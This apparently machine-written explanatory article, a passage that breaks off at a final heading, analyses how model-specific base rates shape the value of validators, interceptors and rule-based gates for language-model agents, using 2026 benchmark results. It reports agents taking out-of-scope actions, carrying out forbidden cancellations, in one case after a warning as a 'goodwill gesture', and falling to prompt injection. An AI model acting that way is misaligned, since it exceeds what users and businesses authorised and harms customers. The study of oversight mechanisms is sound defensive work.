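# Why model-specific base rates matter when deploying safety mitigations for language-model agents

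## How often a model fails sets what a mitigation can do

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through software tools over several steps. It does this by issuing tool calls, which are structured requests to run an operation, such as cancelling a booking, deleting a file or writing to a patient's record. Because a wrong tool call can do damage that wrong text cannot, developers add mitigations, which are any additions to a system meant to reduce a specific failure. A mitigation can only prevent failures that the model would otherwise commit, and models differ widely in how often they commit any particular failure. Most mitigations also block some correct actions. The same mitigation may therefore prevent many failures in one model but be useless or even harmful in another.

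An online shop might have a customer-service agent that can look up an order, check whether it is still eligible for cancellation, and cancel it. When a customer asks to cancel, the agent should check eligibility first, but sometimes it skips the check and cancels an order that has already shipped. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes this failure among those it tests for. The shop can guard against it with a validator, a check that tests an output or proposed action against stated rules and accepts it, rejects it or returns it for repair. Here the rule is that no cancellation runs before an eligibility check. To enforce the rule, the shop also needs an interceptor, a component between the agent and its tools that can stop or change a call before it runs. In Naik and colleagues' design, the interceptor holds each proposed call while three validators examine it. If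 any validator objects, the agent receives the reason and may try again up to twice. If the second retry also fails, the interceptor blocks the call and alerts a person.

Some validators are a few lines of code. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, describes a script that runs before every file edit and blocks the edit if the file's path matches a list of protected files. Other validators use a second language model to check the call. The terms "validator" and "interceptor" are not used consistently. The interceptors working group of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, counts a validator as one type of interceptor, alongside "mutators" that rewrite the call. It is clearer to use "validator" for the test and "interceptor" for the mechanism that blocks the call or lets it through.

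### Five rates

The base rate is how often a particular model, in a particular setup and on particular tasks, commits the targeted failure without the mitigation. If the shop switches to a new model, rewrites the agent's instructions or starts selling concert tickets, it has a new base rate. Developers also replace models every few months, so a rate reported for a named model describes one version in one test at one time. Newer versions have already replaced most of the models that researchers have tested with mitigations.

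Two more rates describe the mitigation. Its capture rate is the share of targeted failures it stops, and its false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions it stops. Researchers often report one minus the capture rate, which Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call the miss rate in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*.

The remaining two rates depend on both the model and the mitigation. The firing rate is how often the mitigation acts, rightly or wrongly, and the residual rate is how often the failure still gets through with the mitigation in place. The firing rate is the easiest of the five to collect, since it takes only a log file, but it is also the easiest to misread. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes auto mode, an interceptor in which a second model checks the agent's tool calls. At one customer,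 the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action, and Anthropic offers this as evidence that the interceptor is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. That may be true, but an agent that rarely does anything unsafe, paired with an interceptor that often blocks harmless actions, could produce the same 10%.

### The accounting

Suppose each task ends in one action that matters, and the interceptor either lets that action run or blocks it. Write *b* for the base rate, *c* for the capture rate and *f* for the false-block rate. As shares of all tasks:

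- failures stopped = *b* × *c*
- residual rate = *b* × (1 − *c*)
- good actions blocked = (1 − *b*) × *f*
- firing rate = *b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

If a model fails on a share *b* of tasks and a mitigation prevents a share *c* of those failures, the mitigation prevents failures on a share *bc* of all tasks, which is at most *b* because *c* cannot exceed 1. For a model that fails on two tasks in a thousand, even a perfect interceptor prevents only two failures per thousand tasks.

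In this example, the shop adds an interceptor with a capture rate of 90% and a false-block rate of 2%, and runs it over 10,000 tasks with two different models.

| Over 10,000 tasks | Model failing on 20% | Model failing on 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Failures without the interceptor | 2,000 | 20 |
| Failures stopped | 1,800 | 18 |
| Failures still getting through | 200 | 2 |
| Good actions blocked | 160 | about 200 |
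| Times the interceptor fires | 1,960 | about 218 |

Both columns use the same software and settings. The interceptor stops one-hundredth as many bad actions for the reliable model as for the unreliable one, but the number of good actions it blocks changes little, because nearly all of the reliable model's tasks and most of the unreliable model's are good. With these settings, it blocks more good actions than bad once the base rate drops below *f* / (*c* + *f*), about 2.2%. For the reliable model, raising the capture rate from 90% to 100% saves only two more tasks in ten thousand, while halving the false-block rate spares about a hundred.

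Counting a blocked good action as equal to a stopped failure is a simplification, and often a poor one. The harm from a false block depends partly on what happens next. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that returns a blocked call to the agent with the reason. The agent usually finds another route, so a mistaken block means one retry. The system stops and turns to a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If a shop's interceptor simply refused a cancellation, the customer would be left with an order they had every right to cancel. Mitigations that redirect an agent partway through a task, like the critic in *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), can also turn a run that was going well into a failure, so assessing them requires recovery and disruption rates as well.

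Whether a rate is measured per task or per tool call also matters. Anthropic reports that in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, auto mode blocked 0.4% of the benign ones. At that rate, if blocks were independent, an agent that makes fifty checked calls per session would have at least one call mistakenly blocked in about 18% of sessions.

### Relative and absolute reduction

The relative reduction in failures is the drop divided by the starting level. For a blocking mitigation, this is (*b* × *c*) / *b* = *c*, so it doesn't depend on the base rate *b*. The interceptor in the table therefore cuts failures by 90% for both models, but the absolute reduction is 18 percentage points for one and 0.18 percentage points for the other.

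Doctors face the same problem with statins, which lower the risk of heart attacks and similar events by roughly 20% across patients of very different risk (Root and Smeeth, *NNTs and NNHs*, 2017). That reduction lowers a ten-year risk of 1% by 0.2 percentage points and a risk of 20% by 4 points. Doctors often convert the absolute reduction into a number needed to treat, the number of patients who must take the drug for one to benefit, which is 500 for the low-risk group and 25 for the high-risk group. By the same measure, the shop's interceptor must check about 6 of the unreliable model's tasks to stop one failure, and about 556 of the reliable model's.

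An average over a mixed group can also mislead. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* describes an invented trial in which treatment reduces every patient's risk by the same 25% in relative terms. Overall, 50 patients must be treated for one to benefit, but the number is 20 for high-risk patients and 100 for the typical patient. A mitigation's average benefit over half a dozen models can similarly mislead someone who deploys only one of them.

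People given only a relative figure have to guess the base rate, and their guesses vary widely. In *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) randomised readers of a BBC news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment to see either "50%" or a fall from 19 to 9 in 100. When asked for the underlying risks, readers of the relative version had a median error of 11 in 100 on the higher risk, while readers of the absolute version had a median error of zero. The comparison is uneven because the second group only had to remember the figure, but people who see only a headline percentage do have to guess. Farmer and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which 57% of patients would choose a medicine when its benefit was described in relative terms, and 15% would choose it when the benefit was described in absolute terms.

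The two measures can differ just as much on real agents. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in the versions available in July 2026. The testers used 72 scenarios of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, and tried each ten times. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants. Anthropic's latest models averaged 0.09% without extra safeguards, and no attacks succeeded with auto mode on. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 19.03% to 5.83% when Codex's automatic reviewer was on. Auto mode therefore had the larger relative reduction, 100% against 69%, but Codex's reviewer had the larger absolute reduction. It prevented about 13 successful attacks per hundred attempts, while auto mode prevented less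 than a tenth of one. Nearly all the protection on the Claude side in this test came from the model. Neither comparison shows which safeguard is better, because each guarded a different model, and Anthropic, which commissioned the test, competes with OpenAI.

### When most alarms are false

For the reliable model in the table, the interceptor fires about 218 times and is right 18 times. The share of firings that are right is its precision:

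precision = *b* × *c* / (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Precision is about 92% for the unreliable model and 8% for the reliable one. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) brought this argument to computer security with a medical example. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is 99% accurate for sick and healthy people alike, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many more healthy people that their false positives far outnumber the true ones. Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, of which twenty come from intruders. Even a detector that catches all twenty must falsely flag no more than about one in 100,000 records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it falsely flags one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are real.

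In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) do the same calculation for calls in which a fraudster uses synthetic audio or video to impersonate someone. They assume 100,000 interactions and a defence that prevents 90% of attacks.

| Share of interactions that are attacks | Legitimate interactions left alone | Attacks prevented | Legitimate interactions disturbed | Precision |
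|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, the defence raises about eleven false alarms for every attack it stops. Its score on the usual measure of detector accuracy would be the same at every base rate in the table. Precision falls when attacks become ten times rarer, and cutting false alarms tenfold restores it almost exactly.

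Axelsson worried that a security officer who sees mostly false alarms will learn to ignore them all. Something similar seems to happen to people who approve a coding agent's actions one by one, when nearly every action is fine. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time once they had answered fifty prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Planted failures are a reasonable way to measure a capture rate like this 89%, but they can't be used to estimate the base rate, because the researchers chose how many to plant.

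A mitigation can still be practical when failures are rare. Auto mode runs a quick filter first, and a slower check reviews only the calls the filter flags. Anthropic reports that the filter alone missed 6.6% of a set of real overreaching actions and blocked 8.5% of benign calls, while the two stages together missed 17% and blocked 0.4%. The 17% is based on only 52 cases. If these rates hold and 0.2% of 10,000 calls are bad, the filter alone would stop about 19 of the 20 bad calls and block nearly 850 good ones, while the full system would stop about 17 and block about 40. Missing two more bad calls to avoid blocking about 800 good ones seems worthwhile unless a single miss would be ruinous.

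Another way is to check fewer actions. Ho and colleagues point out that the effective base rate is higher when a defence checks only high-value decisions. Auto mode, for example, doesn't check file reads or edits inside the project folder. The shop could run its interceptor on cancellations but not on order look-ups.

### Why a high base rate is not enough

A mitigation can bring a large benefit only if the model's base rate of failure is high. A high base rate does not guarantee a large benefit, because the benefit depends on the base rate multiplied by the capture rate, which may also differ from model to model.

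Yang and colleagues ran three coding agents on 128 routine operations tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs, and recorded every action that reached each product's interceptor. The study targeted actions outside the scope the user had authorised.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions proposed | Stopped | Acceptable actions proposed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 11 | 52 | 19 |
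| Codex | 84 | 6 | 116 | 12 |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 7 | 49 | 15 |

Codex had by far the most failures to catch, and its interceptor caught the fewest. Failures were common, yet all three interceptors blocked more good actions than bad ones. Each product pairs its own agent with its own checking model, so the figures don't show how much each contributed to these results. Much of the problem comes from the tasks themselves. The benchmark deliberately leaves the user's wishes vague, and 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs, so a checking model could hardly have enforced them.

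*GuardianAgentBench* shows a milder version of the same pattern. Without the interceptor, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of the 580 scenarios. With it, the model passed 30 of those but failed 2 of the 429 it had previously passed, a net gain of just under five percentage points. GPT-5.2 Pro failed slightly more often, on about 29% of scenarios, but gained only 2.8 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed on about 36% and gained 7.7. Base rates alone cannot explain these differences, but the kind of failure may. Omitting a required call accounted for 57% of GPT-5.2 Pro's failures, 46% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 39% of DeepSeek-V3.2's, and an interceptor that acts on proposed calls probably has more trouble with calls the model never proposes. Naik and colleagues mostly work at Vectara, which sells an agent platform, and the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, both powered the validators and graded the results.

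Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests. On the same recorded actions, the interceptors' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, so the capture rate had depended heavily on what the user wrote. When the agents ran the tasks again with the rules included, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs, so the capture rate could not be measured. The interceptors still blocked about 6% of acceptable actions in Claude Code, 1% in Codex and none in Qwen Code.

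## Rule-based validators for circuit designs and airline bookings

A rule-based validator gives the same verdict on the same input, whichever model produced it. If it fires often on one model and rarely on another over the same tasks, the cause must be the models or chance. Two 2026 studies each tested such a validator on a stronger model and a weaker one, which in both cases was OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. In one study, a validator that checked electronic circuits for wiring mistakes found almost none in the stronger model's designs. In the other, a set of airline booking rules raised both models' success by similar amounts. Newer models have since replaced gpt-4o-mini and most of the others below.

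### Checking a circuit's wiring

Engineers usually simulate a circuit before building it. The simulator reads a netlist, a text file that lists every component and the junctions, called nodes, where its terminals connect. A language model can write a netlist directly, but it has to get both the wiring and the simulator's syntax right. In *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors*, Hedayati Pirouzan (2026) had models describe each circuit in a simpler format and used ordinary code to generate the netlist.

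The format is a typed representation, a list in which each component has a name, a type, a value and an ordered set of nodes. The type must be one of 38 that the program knows, and node 0 is always ground, the zero-volt reference. Each design goes through five steps:

1. Code replaces recognisable synonyms for component types, and a schema check rejects any design that still doesn't fit the format.
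2. If the design has no node 0, code works out which node should be ground and relabels it.
3. The topological validator examines the wiring. It checks that the circuit has a ground, that no pin is left unconnected and that nothing short-circuits a source.
4. If the validator finds a fault, the program describes it to the model and asks for a corrected design, up to a fixed number of times. This is the repair loop.
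5. Code turns the design into a netlist and runs it in ngspice, an open-source simulator.

When a request calls for a part that is not among the 38 types, the program returns an error instead of substituting another part. It did this for one request that called for a relay. Replacing the relay with a switch would have produced a circuit that simulated cleanly but lacked the relay's coil.

Hedayati Pirouzan put the same 150 requests, written in Persian, English or Spanish, to both models.

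| Over 150 circuits | gpt-4o-mini | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Repair loop ran | 67 | 3 |
| Passed the topological validator in the end | 124 | 150 |
| Ran in ngspice | 133 | 149 |
| Contained the requested components | 111 | 143 |
| Model calls per circuit | 1.62 | 1.02 |

The repair loop fixed 44 of gpt-4o-mini's 67 faulty designs, or 29% of all its circuits. The stronger model produced only three faulty designs, and the loop fixed all of them, or 2% of its circuits. Repair worked at least as well on the stronger model's faulty designs, but it improved a smaller share of circuits because so few were faulty. The loop used 0.62 extra model calls per circuit with gpt-4o-mini and 0.02 with the stronger model.

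The stronger model was muse-spark-1.2-contributor. According to Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* page, it has the same weights as Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 but costs less because Meta may train on what users send and receive. Hedayati Pirouzan reported the model's results only in an appendix, saying that other researchers cannot reproduce them. Hedayati Pirouzan did not test how the model's designs would have fared without repair.

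### What the repair loop changed

Hedayati Pirouzan ran that test for gpt-4o-mini on 45 of the circuits, saving each design just before and just after the repair step and testing both versions. Rerunning the program with repair switched off would have produced new designs, and some of the difference in results would have been due to luck.

| Of 45 circuits | Before repair | After repair | Net change |
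|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the topological validator | 18 (40.0%) | 38 (84.4%) | +20 |
| Ran in ngspice | 35 (77.8%) | 41 (91.1%) | +6 |
| Contained the requested components | 30 (66.7%) | 32 (71.1%) | +2 |

Repair made twenty designs topologically valid and none invalid, raising the valid share from 40.0% to 84.4%. The effect on simulation was smaller and less certain, as seven designs started to run and one stopped. Repair helped most with the property the validator tests, so the rise in validity overstates how much the circuits improved.

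The design that stopped running was for a microcontroller reading a temperature sensor. The model repaired an unconnected node by adding a resistor. Every node now had at least two pins, so the validator passed the design, but the new wiring short-circuited the simulated sensor and ngspice could not run it.

Before repair, 27 of these 45 designs (60%) failed the validator. Repair ran on 45% of the full set of 150. The gap may be due to chance or a slightly harder selection of circuits, but it shows how much a base rate can vary even when the model and program stay the same.

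The typed representation probably prevented many failures before the validator ran. When gpt-4o-mini wrote netlists directly, 47.3% of the 150 ran in ngspice, compared with 88.7% with the whole program. Counting every doubtful failure as a success raises the 47.3% to 62.7%. In the 45-circuit test, 77.8% of designs ran before any repair. Of the 79 directly written netlists that failed, 23 used a sub-circuit they never defined, a fault the program's code cannot produce.

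### Faults that only one check finds

The simulator often misses faults that a validator catches. At the end of the run, 26 of gpt-4o-mini's 150 designs still failed the schema check or the topological validator. Sixteen of those 26 ran in ngspice without an error or a warning, and 12 of those 16 had exactly the right components but left one terminal unconnected.

Hedayati Pirouzan demonstrates the danger with a voltage divider, two equal resistors in series between a 5 V supply and ground. The voltage at the midpoint should be 2.50 V. If the lower resistor is disconnected from ground, no current flows, the upper resistor drops no voltage and the midpoint sits at 5.00 V. ngspice simulates both circuits without reporting a problem, so an engineer who looked only at the simulation of the faulty circuit would see a plausible but wrong number, whereas the validator flags the resistor's unconnected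 terminal.

The validator also misses one kind of fault. It accepts any node with at least two pins, so it passes a node between two capacitors. Capacitors block direct current, so the simulator cannot work out a steady voltage there. Seven of gpt-4o-mini's designs passed the validator and then failed in ngspice, mostly with the error that this fault produces. The stronger model's design for one of those seven circuits failed with an identical error, and it was the only one of that model's 150 designs that did not run. The validator's capture rate for this fault will be zero on any model unless its rules change.

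The circuit validator's false-block rate is unknown. The benchmark records which components each circuit should contain, but not whether the finished circuit works, so there is no way to count the working designs that the validator rejected.

### Airline tools that carry out forbidden bookings

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied rule-based checks using a corrected version of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. The agent receives a written company policy, talks to a customer played by another language model, and uses tools to look up and change bookings. To pass a task, it must leave the database in the correct state. The corrections matter because Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the older τ-bench lists known faults in 24 of its 50 airline tasks.

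The airline's tools are policy-permissive, meaning they carry out any well-formed call, even one that the policy forbids. The cancellation tool may check that a reservation exists and then cancel it, even though the fare rules don't allow a cancellation. It returns no error, and the agent may tell the customer that there was no problem. Reddy and colleagues call the result a silent wrong state, and it accounted for 78% of the failures they observed with gpt-4o-mini. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) notes that the airline's own policy document contains two warnings that the booking system doesn't check the cancellation rules.

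Reddy and colleagues placed four "gates" between the agent and these tools. Each gate is a validator and an interceptor in one. It is a short piece of code that reads the proposed call and the current database, then either allows the call or rejects it and gives the agent a reason. No language model takes part in the decision. The gates block these actions:

- cancelling a reservation that is ineligible because of its fare, timing, insurance or flights already flown
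- mispricing free baggage, or removing bags against the policy
- changing the number of passengers
- changing a record that the agent has not yet looked up in the same session.

If a gate crashes, the call goes through. A software fault therefore doesn't block good actions, but a crashed gate gives no protection.

### Similar gains for both models

Reddy and colleagues ran each task five times with and five times without the gates.

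| Over 250 trials | gpt-4o-mini | gpt-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without gates | 29.6% | 61.2% |
| Success with gates | 42.0% | 71.6% |
| Gain, in percentage points | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| 95% confidence interval for the gain | 4.0 to 21.2 | 0.4 to 20.8 |
| Trials in which a gate fired | 83 | 43 |

The result for gpt-4o-mini is fairly solid, because a second run with three times as many trials gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it passed on all five attempts from 8% to 26%. The gpt-5.2 result is much less certain, because Reddy and colleagues did not repeat it and the confidence interval nearly includes zero.

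The gates fired in about half as many trials with gpt-5.2, yet the gain was nearly as large. To see why, Reddy and colleagues split the 50 tasks by whether any gate fired on them. A gate can change the outcome only of a trial in which it fires, so they approximate the total gain as the share of tasks with a firing multiplied by the gain on those tasks. They call this the firing-share decomposition. The exact version also includes the tasks on which no gate fired:

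total gain = *p* × *g*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *g*₀

Here *p* is the share of tasks on which a gate fired at least once, *g*₁ is the gain on those tasks and *g*₀ is the gain on the rest.

| Model | Tasks | Success without gates | Success with gates | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, gate fired | 26 | 13.8% | 33.1% | +19.2 |
| gpt-4o-mini, no gate fired | 24 | 46.7% | 51.7% | +5.0 |
| gpt-5.2, gate fired | 18 | 33.3% | 66.7% | +33.3 |
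| gpt-5.2, no gate fired | 32 | 76.9% | 74.4% | −2.5 |

The gates fired on 52% of gpt-4o-mini's tasks. Its success rate rose by 19.2 points on those tasks and by 5.0 points on the rest, for an overall gain of 12.4 points (0.52 × 19.2 + 0.48 × 5.0). The gates fired on fewer of gpt-5.2's tasks (36%), but its success rate rose by more on those tasks (33.3 points). It fell by 2.5 points on the rest, so the overall gain was 10.4 points (0.36 × 33.3 − 0.64 × 2.5). The changes on tasks where no gate fired are probably due to chance.

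The share in the formula always has to be a share of tasks. A gate fired on 52% of gpt-4o-mini's tasks but in only 33% of its trials, so using the share of trials would give the wrong total.

### What happens after a rejection

The gain per task was most likely larger for gpt-5.2 because a gate only stops the wrong action, and the agent must still find the right one. On one task, gpt-4o-mini repeatedly triggered the same rejection and failed all five attempts. A stronger model is probably better at using a rejection to correct its next action. If a model recovers badly, a gate may therefore stop more of its failures but bring a smaller gain in completed tasks.

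The reason given with a rejection may also contribute to a validator's effect. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the reason from that of the block. Zhang and colleagues came closer to separating the two. They had a language model turn the airline policy into 16 rules, then applied the rules to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B in three ways, with 100 runs for each.

| How the rules reached the agent | Success | Forbidden changes carried out |
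|---|---|---|
| Not at all, beyond the written policy | 39% | 26 |
| As facts shown when it looked up or changed a record | 52% | 4 |
| As a warning, after which an identical call went through | 49% | 8 |
| As a block | 54% | 0 |

The three success rates with the rules are too close to rank. Most of the gain in completed tasks may therefore come from telling the agent the relevant facts, which requires no blocking. But only blocking stopped every forbidden change. After one warning, the agent still went ahead with a cancellation as a "goodwill gesture" because the customer claimed a colleague had promised it.

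### Which gates were right

Reddy and colleagues also audited each gate individually. They counted a rejection as wrong if the task's reference solution includes the rejected call, and as right otherwise.

| Gate | Rejections | Right | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 0 | 100% |
| Look up before changing | 90 | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 | 5% |
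| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% |

Together the four gates were right in 242 of 302 rejections, or 80%, but the baggage gate's rejections were nearly always wrong. An airline that installed all four because of the overall gain would refuse many legitimate baggage changes.

The audit pools rejections from several runs without separating the models, so we can't assume that gpt-5.2 tried to break a rule in all 43 of its trials in which a gate fired. The baggage gate may have fired by mistake in some of them. On three tasks where a gate fired, gpt-5.2 also succeeded less often with the gates on, which Reddy and colleagues interpret as real harm from overblocking.

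They conclude that the cancellation gate produced nearly all the gain, partly because removing it lowered success in a test that also included a fifth gate, while removing any one of the others raised it. That comparison is weak evidence. Removing the passenger-count gate appeared to help even though it had fired only nine times, correctly each time, so much of the variation is probably noise. The 161 correct rejections are better evidence, as are the results on a task in which the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. With the gates on, gpt-4o-mini and the related gpt-4.1 passed this task in all 16 attempts, while no version without gates passed more than one in 16. The customer's false claims don't affect the gate because it checks only the booking.

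Developers can find a bad rule before it blocks a real customer by testing it on recorded conversations. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) automatically turned written policies into rules and replayed them over conversations recorded without the rules in place. One draft rule would have refused 95.9% of the tool calls it covered in conversations where the agent had completed the task correctly.

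### When tools enforce their own rules

Gates add little when the tools already block forbidden actions. In the retail part of τ²-bench, the tool that cancels an order first checks that the order is still pending and that the reason is valid. If either check fails, the tool returns an error and changes nothing, and the agent can try something else.

With Reddy and colleagues' gates, successful trials on eight retail tasks fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, a difference well within chance. Much of the drop came from a programming mistake that made the gates block corrected calls the tool would have accepted, so even a redundant check can do harm if it is badly written. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, another benchmark of tool use, a gate that checked whether calls matched the available tools never fired in 200 tasks.

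A high firing rate can hide this redundancy. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) put rule-based checks around five of Alibaba's Qwen models on retail, airline and telecom tasks. The checks stopped 1,702 calls in 2,780 guarded runs. In 1,390 unguarded runs, at least 33 forbidden calls went through and changed something. Part of the gap comes from agents repeating blocked calls. Another part comes from 551 stopped calls that did not fit the agent's tools, most of them attempts by telecom agents to operate the customer's own device. To estimate how much harm such checks will prevent, a developer has to count the bad changes that would have happened without them, which can be far fewer than the bad calls.

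Whether a validator is redundant depends on the rule as well as the tool. Yu and colleagues found that 30.8% of an unguarded agent's changes in the same retail environment broke the written policy, and that their gates cut this to 6.9%. The policy requires the customer's confirmation, for example, which a tool cannot verify by checking only the order. The shop's cancellation tool might reliably reject cancellations of shipped orders but still cancel an order that the customer only asked about.

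### Why a stronger model may still need the check

Moving to the stronger model cut the use of the circuit repair loop 22-fold, but only roughly halved the number of trials in which an airline gate fired. The comparison is loose because the stronger models came from different companies and did different work. One plausible explanation is that better models make fewer slips, such as leaving a wire unconnected, whereas airline agents often break rules because customers talk them into it, and a model that is good at bookings isn't necessarily good at refusing them.

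*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) also tested models on airline tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o broke at least one enforceable rule in 52% of tasks and GPT-5 in 20%. Rule-based checks raised GPT-4o's success rate from 36% to 48%, but GPT-5's only from 68% to 70%. With 50 tasks, each run once, neither gain is statistically significant. The results are still consistent with better models needing the checks less, though the ten-point gain that Reddy and colleagues found for gpt-5.2 doesn't fit that pattern well.

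A model's size is a poor guide to its base rate. Zhang and colleagues counted the runs in which each of four models attempted a change that the researchers' airline rules would have blocked.

| Model | Runs with a blockable violation | Success without the gate | Success with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 39% | 54% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 24% | not reported | not run |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 3.5% | 73% | 75.5% |
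| Qwen3.5-9B | 3% | 71% | not run |

The number at the end of each Qwen name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. The largest Qwen model attempted blockable violations about eight times as often as the smallest, but it also belongs to an older generation, and Zhang and colleagues caution that four models are too few to separate the effects of size, age and training. In Yu and colleagues' airline tests, Llama-3.3-70B broke the policy in 86.9% of its changes, and a 26-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family did so in 66.3%. The Gemma figure falls to 36.8% under a more lenient reading of the rule on customer confirmation, so a base rate also depends on how strictly the evaluator reads the rules.

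A model's overall failure rate can also be misleading. Qwen3.6-35B made at least one wrong change in 57 of its 200 unguarded runs, but only 7 runs contained a change that the rules could have blocked. In most of the others, it chose the wrong flight, payment method or passenger details for a booking that the policy allowed. A developer who saw only the overall rate might expect the gate to help a lot, but it made no clear difference.

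The same models can rank differently on two kinds of failure. Without checks, the two smallest Qwen models that Sankar and colleagues tested broke the customer-service policy in about 15% of runs, and the three larger ones in 5 to 8%, according to a language model that graded the transcripts. But direct prompt injection, in which the attacker's instruction comes in the request itself, succeeded 46.7% of the time against the smallest model and 74.4% against one about eleven times its size. The smallest model also completed far fewer ordinary tasks in that test, so it may have been too weak to carry out many of the attacks.

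Capability still partly predicts compliance. On Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaderboard, the three most accurate of eleven agents also have the three highest scores for following policy. Among the other eight, more accurate agents don't always comply better. One that completed 59.2% of tasks scored 0.92 for compliance, while another that completed 73.8% scored 0.88.

Checking the base rate first can make testing a gate unnecessary. Before running Qwen3.5-9B, Zhang and colleagues decided to try the gate on it only if at least 15% of its unguarded runs contained a blockable violation. The figure was 3%, so they did not test the gate on that model.

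## A tool-call interceptor tested on four models

A few lines of code can check whether a fare allows a cancellation, but a rule for when an agent should email a spreadsheet or loosen a file's permissions is much harder to write, so some interceptors use a machine-learning model to decide. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) tested one such interceptor on four models. It cut unsafe actions by 33% overall, but by 58% for one model and only 17% for the one with by far the highest base rate.

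All three authors are affiliated with Responsible AI Labs, which makes the interceptor. The *RAIL Score Python SDK* page on PyPI lists tool-call evaluation as a feature of the company's software.

### Four conditions

The test used 400 scenarios, 80 each in financial transactions, health-care data, email, files and databases, and system administration. Three annotators agreed on a safety label for each one. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which newer models have since replaced, went through every scenario in four conditions:

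- With no guardrail, every tool call ran.
- With the text check, the software scored what the agent wrote, and that score decided whether the tool call could run.
- With the pre-action check, the software scored the proposed call itself, taking into account the tool's riskiness, the arguments, the user's request and the agent's reasoning. It then allowed the call, attached a warning or blocked it.
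- With plan revision, the pre-action check also returned blocked calls to the agent with feedback, so that the agent could choose another action.

| Unsafe actions carried out | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 8.0% | 16.8% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Text check | 7.2% | 14.0% | 2.4% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| Pre-action check | 5.2% | 13.2% | 6.8% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
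| Pre-action check with plan revision | 4.4% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 7.1% |
| Absolute reduction with plan revision, in points | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Relative reduction with plan revision | 45% | 17% | 25% | 58% | 33% |

The relative reduction is an estimate of the capture rate, so even the best version seems to have stopped only about a third of unsafe calls. GPT-5.2 and Claude started from the same base rate, but the drop was nearly twice as large for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.3 had twice as many unsafe actions to prevent as GPT-5.2, but the interceptor prevented fewer. If it had captured the same share of unsafe calls for GPT-5.3 as for Gemini, GPT-5.3's rate would have fallen to 7.0% instead of 14.0%.

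Plan revision added little to the pre-action check, and the difference is well within chance. Agents revised their plans 31 times and never switched to a different unsafe call. This is encouraging, but with only 31 revisions, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

Unsafe actions were also concentrated in system administration and file or database operations, which each had a base rate of 21.5% and together accounted for about four-fifths of all unsafe actions. With plan revision, the rate fell to 10.5% for file and database operations but only to 16.5% for system administration. A company whose agent only sends email would learn little about that agent's base rate from the 10.6% average.

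The interceptor seems to have interfered little with the agents' work in this test. Verma and colleagues report false-positive rates of about 2% for all three versions, and task completion of 70 to 71% in every condition. Completion is listed as 34 to 38% in one of their chart captions, so the actual rate is uncertain, but neither set of figures suggests a large drop.

### How many cases lie behind the percentages

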